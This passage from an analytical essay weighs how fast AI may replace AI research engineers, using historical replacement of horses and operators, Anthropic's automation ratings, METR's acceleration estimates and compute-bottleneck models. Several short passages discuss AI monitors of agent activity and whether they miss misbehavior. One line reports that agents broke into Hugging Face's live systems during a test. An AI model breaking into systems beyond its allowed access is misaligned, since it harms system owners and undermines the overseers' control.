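years. The table gives this time for three rates of progress:

| Range of break-even points (*k*) | Machine gets 20% better per decade | Cost falls 20% per year | Cost halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all uses alike) | immediate | immediate | immediate |
| 2 | 38 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 126 years | 10 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 253 years | 21 years | 7 years |

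Steady progress can cause sudden replacement if the uses are similar or the progress is fast. At 20 percent a decade, engines would improve by only 44 percent in twenty years. For progress that slow to replace most horses in that time, nearly all of their uses would have had to reach break-even within that range. But the uses differed too much for that. In 1940 tractors supplied 79 percent of farm power in the Pacific states but only 31 percent in the group of southern states that includes Alabama and Mississippi.

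The formula leaves out long-lived equipment, contracts and falling prices for the old method, all of which lengthen the transition. It also assumes that everyone knows where the break-even points are. Zhao warns in *Step changes from steady progress* that people who are far from being overtaken tend to estimate how much time they have left from the long period in which machines improve with little visible effect, but the final stretch before replacement can be much shorter.

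A role contains many tasks, and each can have a different break-even point. In a role with ten equal tasks, machines might take over one task each year, with each changeover taking only a few months. After nine years machines do 90 percent of the work, but the employer still needs people for the remaining task. The role ends in the tenth year. The differences among tasks have delayed that end by nine years, but the final changeover still takes only a few months. Across many employers the role disappears more gradually, because they reach that point in different years.

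### Are engineers like horses?

*Software Engineers Are Not Horses*, published by the blogger dr0l3 in June 2026, argues that horses provided only two services, carrying and pulling, and that the engine could do both. Besides writing code, a software engineer specifies, checks, persuades and coordinates, so a machine that writes good code replaces only part of the job.

Farm horses, like human workers, did many different tasks, which slowed their replacement but didn't prevent it. Pulling a plow, a cultivator and a hay wagon are all "pulling", but tractor makers needed about thirty years to get from the first to the last. Any job looks simple if it is described broadly enough, including "turning ideas into working code". The objection that a role involves many tasks is still fair against anyone who infers the end of a role from a single task.

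Both dr0l3 and *What about the horses* make the stronger point that people can use the new machines. Engines never made a horse more productive, and horses "can't drive a tractor". An engineer with a good AI model gets more done, but, as in the O-ring account, this protects the role only while the model needs a person. DeLong similarly expects software engineers to benefit from AI in the short to medium run, but warns that any bundle of tasks may become "horse-like" later.

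Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least inferior to the machine. Horses had one too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight a day, and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. If the horse plows an acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles, so the horse is still useful. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse's daily upkeep, the owner is better off without the horse. An employer can compare the value a worker adds with the worker's salary in the same way.

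Horses also could not retrain, strike or vote. Firemen and typesetters kept their pay for years through their unions, and engineers might do the same. Retraining helps the person but does not make the role any safer. The horses' lack of bargaining power did not make their disappearance especially abrupt. Many farmers kept old animals out of attachment, and in 1940 federally inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms.

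### Jones's own case

Jones's third example avoids some of these problems, because it concerns an employee of an AI company who could use the new tool himself. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new hires. In December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, he was getting 80 percent fewer questions, and Claude was answering 30,000 a month at what Jones puts at a thousandth of his cost.

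Conffab's *Horses* (2025), a conference site's note on the essay, describes the chart behind these numbers as showing a gradual decline in human answers and a sharp rise in Claude's from October 2024. Most of that rise came from questions that staff had not been asking these colleagues, perhaps because they did not want to interrupt them. If the whole group lost 80 percent of its questions, Claude took over about 3,200 a month from people, roughly a ninth of what it was answering.

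Conditions strongly favored a fast switch. New hires could choose for each question whether to ask Claude or a colleague, and they needed nobody's permission. They could often catch a mistake by trying out the answer. There was no old equipment to wear out and no contract to renegotiate. Six months is therefore probably close to the fastest that a workplace will hand over a task. It is still good evidence that the adoption lag for some tasks inside an AI company is months, rather than the decades AT&T needed.

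This example is much weaker evidence of how long it takes to displace people from the whole role. Jones points out that answering questions was only part of his job, and he was still at Anthropic when he published the essay. He also chose this task because the change was so striking, whereas tasks that Claude could not yet do would have produced flat lines.

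## How much of AI research engineering do machines do now?

Jones described one task that Claude took over within months. In September 2026, Anthropic published ratings for the full range of work involved in building its models. Claude led about 26 percent of that work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Claude wrote most of the code at Anthropic, and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but people still directed or checked every kind of task. Estimates of how much each researcher or engineer gets done with AI are far less certain, ranging from about 2.5 to about 10 times as much as without it.

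### How Anthropic rates its own work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is meant to let outsiders track how much AI research is done by AI. It rates this on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic describes Claude as collaborating at level 3 and as leading under a person's supervision at level 4.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative. Claude led 26 percent, which leaves roughly two-thirds in which Claude and a person worked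 closely together.

The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months probably makes the change in the work look more abrupt than it was. If Claude did most of a task in February but needed slightly too much direction to count as leading it, a small improvement would have moved the whole task up a level. Many tasks near the boundary could have moved at about the same time. Similarly, a steadily improving chess program starts winning most of its games within a few years. For the same reason, a low share of fully autonomous work today is weak evidence that the share will stay low.

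Some of the work is also new, so Claude can lead a quarter of it without having taken over a quarter of what engineers used to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it, so without Claude it would probably never have been done.

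Using Claude to rate Claude is a weakness because a model may overrate its own contribution or misjudge how much thinking a person did before typing a request. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check measurements like these.

People can supervise AI systems without watching every action. According to IT之家, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these go to a person. The monitors are designed to detect dangerous behavior, so engineers still have to check the quality of the work separately.

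### Eight times as much code

Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, AI wrote only a few percent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

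Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output *R* depends on the amount of code, *C*, and on everything else the researcher does, *N*, such as thinking and discussing results:

$$R = C^a N^{1-a}$$

The exponent *a* is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, output rises only by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, because extra code adds less and less when the thinking behind it hasn't increased.

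The formula assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code, but they might use the time that AI saves for other work. If coding falls to 17 percent of their time, they must write code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. In a more general version of the model, their total output still rises to about 2.8 times its previous level. Kwa also rules out the extreme case in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double the time they spend on everything else, so they would need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

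The bigger doubt is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI often writes longer code than people do for the same function. If it is 1.8 times as long, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful, and AI may speed up writing simple code more than writing the code that an expensive experiment depends on.

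Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, and he considers a value below 2 unlikely. Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times, which would give an uplift of only 1.6. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding.

### What engineers believe about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with it as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

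A randomized trial gives good reason to doubt such estimates. METR ran it in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

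The developers in the trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold, close to Kwa's estimate. But nobody knows whether the error is still that large, since Anthropic's staff have much better models than the developers did and much more practice using them.

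In a follow-up that METR began later in 2025, developers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took about 4 percent less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). These figures may understate the benefit, because many developers refused to do without AI on the tasks where they thought it would help most. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find developers willing to work without them, which makes this kind of trial difficult to repeat.

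METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can also measure how fast the models improve instead of how fast people work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this using data from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not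 pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

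METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A doubling in the speed of progress gives this figure if AI accounts for 80 percent of the doubling on a multiplicative scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$).

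Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

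*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread, offers a different explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems at length before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

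This explanation fits the public data well. It would also partly account for why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's faster progress is then already part of the earlier trend. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace up since then, but its reasons are redacted.

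Another possibility is that much of the gain came in one step. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and that including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been a jump followed by a faster trend than before, in which case the lasting acceleration is smaller than it looks.

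Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about a doubling, and Anthropic's July models may already have crossed it, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

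### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers' speedup is roughly tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra assumes in her calculation that models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but training compute keeps growing at the old rate, so algorithms have to make up the whole difference. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, they must improve $1 + 1/s$ times as fast to double the total pace. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens the range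 to between 2 and 3, partly because AI may have caused only some of the acceleration.

She then assumes a simple formula in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of researchers' labor and to the square root of the computing power available for experiments. For progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast without extra computing power, labor must therefore be 4 to 9 times as productive.

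The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so researchers need increasing uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the uplift is now about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

Each assumption makes a large difference. If algorithms need to improve 2.5 times as fast, and labor and computing power matter equally, the implied uplift is about 6. Giving labor an exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 lowers that to under 5, and an exponent of 0.4 raises it to nearly 10. Cotra's formula also credits labor with any gain from AI making experiments need less computing power. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude rewrites code to speed up the training of a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled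 researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, but even much smaller speedups would let researchers run more experiments on the same machines.

Other groups have made the same conversion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an estimate of its own and discusses two others:

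| Estimate | Labor uplift needed to double the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 |
| Cotra, after months of faster progress | about 10 |
| Anthropic, as Redwood interprets it | about 40 |

Anthropic's figure comes from its statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. If that were right, the doubling that METR measured could hardly be due to AI, since nobody claims that Anthropic's researchers are working 40 times as fast. Cotra notes that staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which agrees with her estimate, but self-reports of this kind proved unreliable in METR's trial.

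The automation index suggests an uplift of less than tenfold, or at least shows what a tenfold uplift would require. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took people no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, output per person would rise by only 35 percent. For a tenfold rise, people would have to do that other work more than seven times as fast. This is possible, since Claude does large parts of most of it, but it would be a remarkable gain for work that people still direct closely. The shares in the index may not correspond exactly to working time, and Claude may have led more of the work by October than in August.

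Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is for the second quarter of 2026 and covers only coding, so he and Cotra could both be right if the newer models help much more. A fourfold difference within a few months still seems large. The true uplift is probably between their figures, unless AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

An uplift of 10 would also fall short of automating the role. In terms of the earlier employment calculation, machines would have removed 90 percent of the human time needed for each unit of research, but progress would still depend on the people doing the remaining 10 percent.

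### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. By "intern" it means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal, based on its own measurements.

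This standard covers tasks rather than a whole role, despite its name, because someone else has to define the work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but even that system would work under human supervision.

Daily work at OpenAI has changed in ways similar to those at Anthropic. Researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and write code faster and run more experiments. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these activities because research has other bottlenecks. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that its models wrote or co-wrote about as large a share of its code as Claude did at Anthropic, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. "Co-wrote" could cover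 anything from a finished program to a few suggested lines.

Google DeepMind's best-known example, AlphaEvolve, is older and narrower. Presented in May 2025, it is an AI agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. It made one important part of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, but this shortened training as a whole by only 1 percent, which implies that the part took up about a twentieth of the training time. A large gain on one task can therefore mean a small one overall, though even this saving was valuable because training is so expensive.

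The companies are hard to compare because each chooses what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers, but it may not have automated the most.

### Time horizons

Tests of the models themselves are easier to compare. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long human experts need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

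Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven.

Growth has been faster than experts expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this prediction looked much too conservative.

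But the measurements have become much less precise. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests contained few very long tasks, the models could already do nearly all of them, and METR often had to guess how long people would need.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The jump from four minutes to an hour and a half covered most of the range where difficulty barely rises, so the eightfold rise in the following year may have been the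 greater achievement, even though it looks slower.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that most existing tests use tasks with answers a computer can check. Companies can train models on such tasks automatically, so the models may improve faster on them than on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration it could detect was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

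### What people still do better

Research engineers also have to make decisions that no computer can check quickly, such as which experiment is worth running. Anthropic tested Claude on such decisions using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. A second Claude, given the outcome of the session, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. By this measure, the best model in November 2025 gave the better suggestion 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

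Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these results do not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same moments.

Claude does much better when people choose the problem and decide how to score the result. In another project, Anthropic asked whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all their own experiments,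 but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

METR's November update included a task without a ready-made score, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research engineers routinely design evaluations, and the work includes plenty of coding that current models could do easily, but the difficult part is deciding what is worth measuring.

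## Would the historical causes of delay hold inside an AI lab?

Most of the causes that delayed earlier machines for decades are weak inside an AI company. Research engineers have no union contract, a new model can reach every team on the same day, and AI agents already work with the same tools as the staff. Research is still hard to check, and AI companies also face a shortage of computing power, a problem AT&T did not have. That shortage could slow research a great deal but would do little to keep people in the job.

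### Interdependence

How AT&T connected calls affected billing, telephone numbers and much else, so a better switch was of little use until the rest of the company had changed. A research engineer's tasks affect each other at least as much. Faster coding leads to more experiments, which compete for the same chips and produce more results for colleagues to review. Those results determine which experiments are worth running next.

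Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a distinction between point solutions, which fit into an existing way of working, and system solutions, which require a new one. Software that detects fraudulent payments is a point solution. Barcode scanners were closer to a system solution, because shops also needed inventory software, new labels from suppliers and retrained staff to get the full benefit.

A coding agent is close to a point solution. It edits the same files and runs the same tests as an engineer, so a company can use it for one task and leave the next to a person. Mixing people and machines this way costs an AI company little, at least at first, whereas it was expensive in Feigenbaum and Gross's model of AT&T.

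Mixing people and agents becomes less efficient as agents speed up. An engineer can read the code of one agent but not of dozens, so the company gains more from having agents do the reviewing too. Anthropic has already done this with security monitoring. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's figures on a Korean developers' forum, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform in August. AI monitors covered all agent activity, and people reviewed very little of it. Interdependence kept telephone operators in their jobs for longer, but at an AI company it could eventually lead managers to automate the remaining tasks sooner.

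### Copying software

AT&T had to install and maintain machines in every exchange, which is why small towns waited so long. An AI company pays to train a model once, and it would pay most of that cost anyway to have something to sell. After that, even the smallest team can use the model. This removes the main reason AT&T took another 59 years to finish automating after it introduced its first dial telephones.

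However, every running copy needs chips, which the company also wants for experiments, training and customers. Human engineers don't need chips to think, so a chip shortage gives them some advantage over agents. The size of that advantage depends on what agents cost.

### What an agent costs

Jones estimated that Claude answered colleagues' questions at a thousandth of his own cost. The gap is much smaller for research. In Anthropic's experiment on using a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one, agents used about $18,000 of computing power in 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. Two researchers had spent about a week on the same problem. AI companies don't publish what a research engineer costs them, but at an assumed $500,000 a year, or $250 an hour, the researchers' week would have cost $20,000, about as much as the agents.

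The agents got much better results for the money. The comparison understates their advantage, because the $18,000 probably includes the cost of the agents' experiments, while the salary figure leaves out the cost of the researchers' experiments. But the problem had a clear score, which suits agents unusually well.

At $22.50 an hour, an agent working day and night would cost about $197,000 a year. Chips would have to become eleven times as expensive before an hour of its work cost as much as an hour of an engineer's, so the chip shortage gives engineers little protection on routine work. But 30,000 agents running all year at that rate would cost nearly $6 billion, as much as about 12,000 engineers. Anthropic probably pays less, since many agents do lighter work.

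Salaries also make up a smaller share of the budget at an AI company than they did at AT&T, where operators were more than half of the workforce. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), from the AI-written site Barlark, cites Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than the computing power for research and development. An AI company therefore saves relatively little by dismissing its engineers.

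We can estimate when dismissing them would pay. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models the pace of software progress as proportional to

$$L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labor, whether from people or AI, and *K* is the computing power for experiments. Suppose that salaries take a fifth of the research budget and computing power the rest. Without salaries, the company could buy 25 percent more computing power. That would speed up software progress by 11 percent if the extra chips only ran experiments, and by 25 percent if the company could expand experiments and AI labor equally.

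Dismissing everyone would therefore be worthwhile only if losing the people slowed research by less than about 10 to 20 percent. A company whose research would slow by slightly under 25 percent would just pass Cotra's dismissal test, but it would still do better to keep its engineers.

### Demand for research

So far, companies seem to be using their higher productivity to do more research rather than to employ fewer people. Cotra assumes in her calculation that the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate. In the earlier demand formula, this is the elastic case, where cheaper output leads to more jobs.

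Demand for research may also take longer to run out than demand for cloth did. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that AI companies see themselves as in a race and fear falling behind if they don't use AI to develop AI. Such a company has a use for almost any increase in research. It will keep hiring engineers as long as another engineer adds more to its research than the same money spent on chips.

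Higher demand doesn't protect the role once people have no tasks left. It may stop protecting many engineers before then if the company lacks the computing power to test all their ideas.

### The computing bottleneck

Some economists expect strong bottlenecks in AI research. They argue that progress needs both labor and experiments, and that an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that, on this view, progress should hardly speed up if AI speeds up labor while computing power grows at the old rate.

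Researchers at AI companies have raised a milder version of this concern. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five of them considered what would happen if each employee were replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The interviewers concluded that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, despite 900 times as much labor.

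How much a shortage matters depends on how well labor can substitute for experiments, for instance by choosing them better or making them smaller. A more general version of Greenblatt's formula allows for this:

$$S = \left(0.55\,L^{\rho} + 0.45\,K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*S* is the pace of software progress, and *S*, *L* and *K* all start at 1. When *ρ* is close to 0, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. As *ρ* becomes more negative, labor and experiments become worse substitutes, until progress depends only on whichever is scarcer. The table shows the pace when labor increases and computing power stays at 1:

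| Can labor replace experiments? | 10 times the labor | 900 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*ρ* very negative) | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Partly (*ρ* = −0.5) | 2.6× | 4.6× | 4.9× |
| Fairly well (*ρ* near 0) | 3.5× | 42× | no limit |

Davidson thinks that the doubling of progress at Anthropic rules out the strong view, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later. The middle row shows how. Ten times the labor makes software progress 2.6 times as fast, which fits Cotra's estimate that algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, but even unlimited labor could make it at most 4.9 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula fits the same evidence if the true uplift is about 6 rather than 10, so we can't tell from the measurements so far whether a limit is near.

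The evidence against the strong view also depends on Davidson's assumption that only labor has accelerated, which may be wrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the explanation, but experiment compute could still have grown faster. If it did, both inputs accelerated, and the doubling no longer rules out even a strict bottleneck.

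Barlark summarizes Tadepalli's estimate that AI would account for 44 percent of the acceleration and extra computing power for 36 percent, whereas METR attributes 80 percent to AI. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. AI's share would be larger if additional computing power became much more expensive as Anthropic used more of it, but to reach 80 percent, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time use doubled. Barlark also quotes a researcher who reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

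Companies can postpone a shortage by moving chips from other uses, but only to a limited extent. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), research and development on AI capabilities already uses 66 percent of a company's computing power, so taking the rest would give it only about 50 percent more.

Labs have more room to grow by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Their computing power can therefore grow faster than world supply for now, but perhaps not for more than a few years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit either. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration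 over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

So a severe shortage looks more likely in a few years than in 2027. Another possible limit, which Davidson mentions, is that some better algorithms may only emerge at larger scales of training. Progress on those would have to wait for bigger training runs, no matter how many researchers or agents were available.

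But slow research doesn't keep people employed, because *L* includes the work of both people and AI, and both need experiments. A shortage of experiments makes it more valuable to choose them well, which favors people only while they choose better than AI.

With a strong bottleneck, automation could even reduce the number of engineers without speeding up research. Suppose a company has enough chips to test 1,000 ideas a month, and each engineer can prepare ten of them, so the company employs 100 engineers. If agents let each engineer prepare 100 ideas, the company needs only ten engineers, but it still tests only 1,000 ideas a month.

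### Checking work that is hard to judge

Passengers could tell within a few rides whether an automatic elevator worked. Research gives slower and less reliable feedback. A program can pass its tests and still spoil an experiment, and an improvement that works on a small model may disappear on a large one. As long as people have to check for such problems, this limits how much the agents can accomplish. At the rates above, an hour of an engineer's checking costs as much as eleven hours of an agent's work.

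A track record can replace some of this checking, but companies will acquire one much faster for some tasks than for others. Suppose a company wants to be 95 percent confident that an agent fails at a task less than once in 1,000 attempts. It needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Thousands of agents making small code changes could complete that many within a day, but it would take 750 years for a decision the company makes four times a year, such as starting a large training run.

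People will therefore probably keep making the rare and expensive decisions the longest, even if AI is already better at them. New models make it harder to establish a track record, since one model's record is only partly relevant to the next. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure, which is difficult in research.

Companies can use AI to check AI, as Anthropic does with its monitors. Park reports that these monitors blocked 0.002 percent of activity in August. This could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed most of what went wrong. Park's summary lists two things that outsiders would need to tell the difference: how often the monitors catch known cases of misbehavior, and independent attempts to get past them.

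Distrust delays automation only if companies act on it. A company that fears falling behind can decide to check the AI's work less, which removes the delay even though the AI is no more reliable.

### Rules and proposals to slow down

Research engineers don't need a license, and no union contract reserves their work for people the way the 1937 agreement reserved work for locomotive firemen. Linch suggests forming a union as one way AI company employees could respond to the risks. Linch's concern is safety, but such a union might one day bargain over jobs too.

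Liability would probably slow automation inside an AI lab only indirectly. A company may be liable for damage its model causes whether people or agents wrote the training code, so it has a reason to check agents' work but not to have people write the code.

According to Cotra's summary, the doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy requires that the company observe or expect the faster progress and that AI be a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Neither condition concerns how many people the company employs, so the policy could lead to stronger safeguards without protecting engineers' jobs.

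Proposals to slow the whole industry could have a larger effect. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). He said that "we owe it to humanity to try", according to Chen's *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (2026).

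Amodei's two main reasons, according to Park, were that AI had begun to build its own successors across the industry and that a group of agents had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of OpenAI's models. A statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make the pace of automated AI development controllable.

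The plan requires competitors to slow down together, so each must be able to check what the others are doing. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports Anthropic's view that computing power could be a critical lever because it is among the easiest inputs to verify. Dean and Larsen propose a slowdown of this kind, and in their example the share of computing power for capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent.

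By Greenblatt's formula, a cut of that size would slow software progress by 42 percent if research labor stayed the same. If AI did nearly all the work and the company had to cut its agents in proportion, progress would slow by 70 percent. Dean and Larsen think companies under pressure could cheat a basic system for logging chip use, but stricter audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

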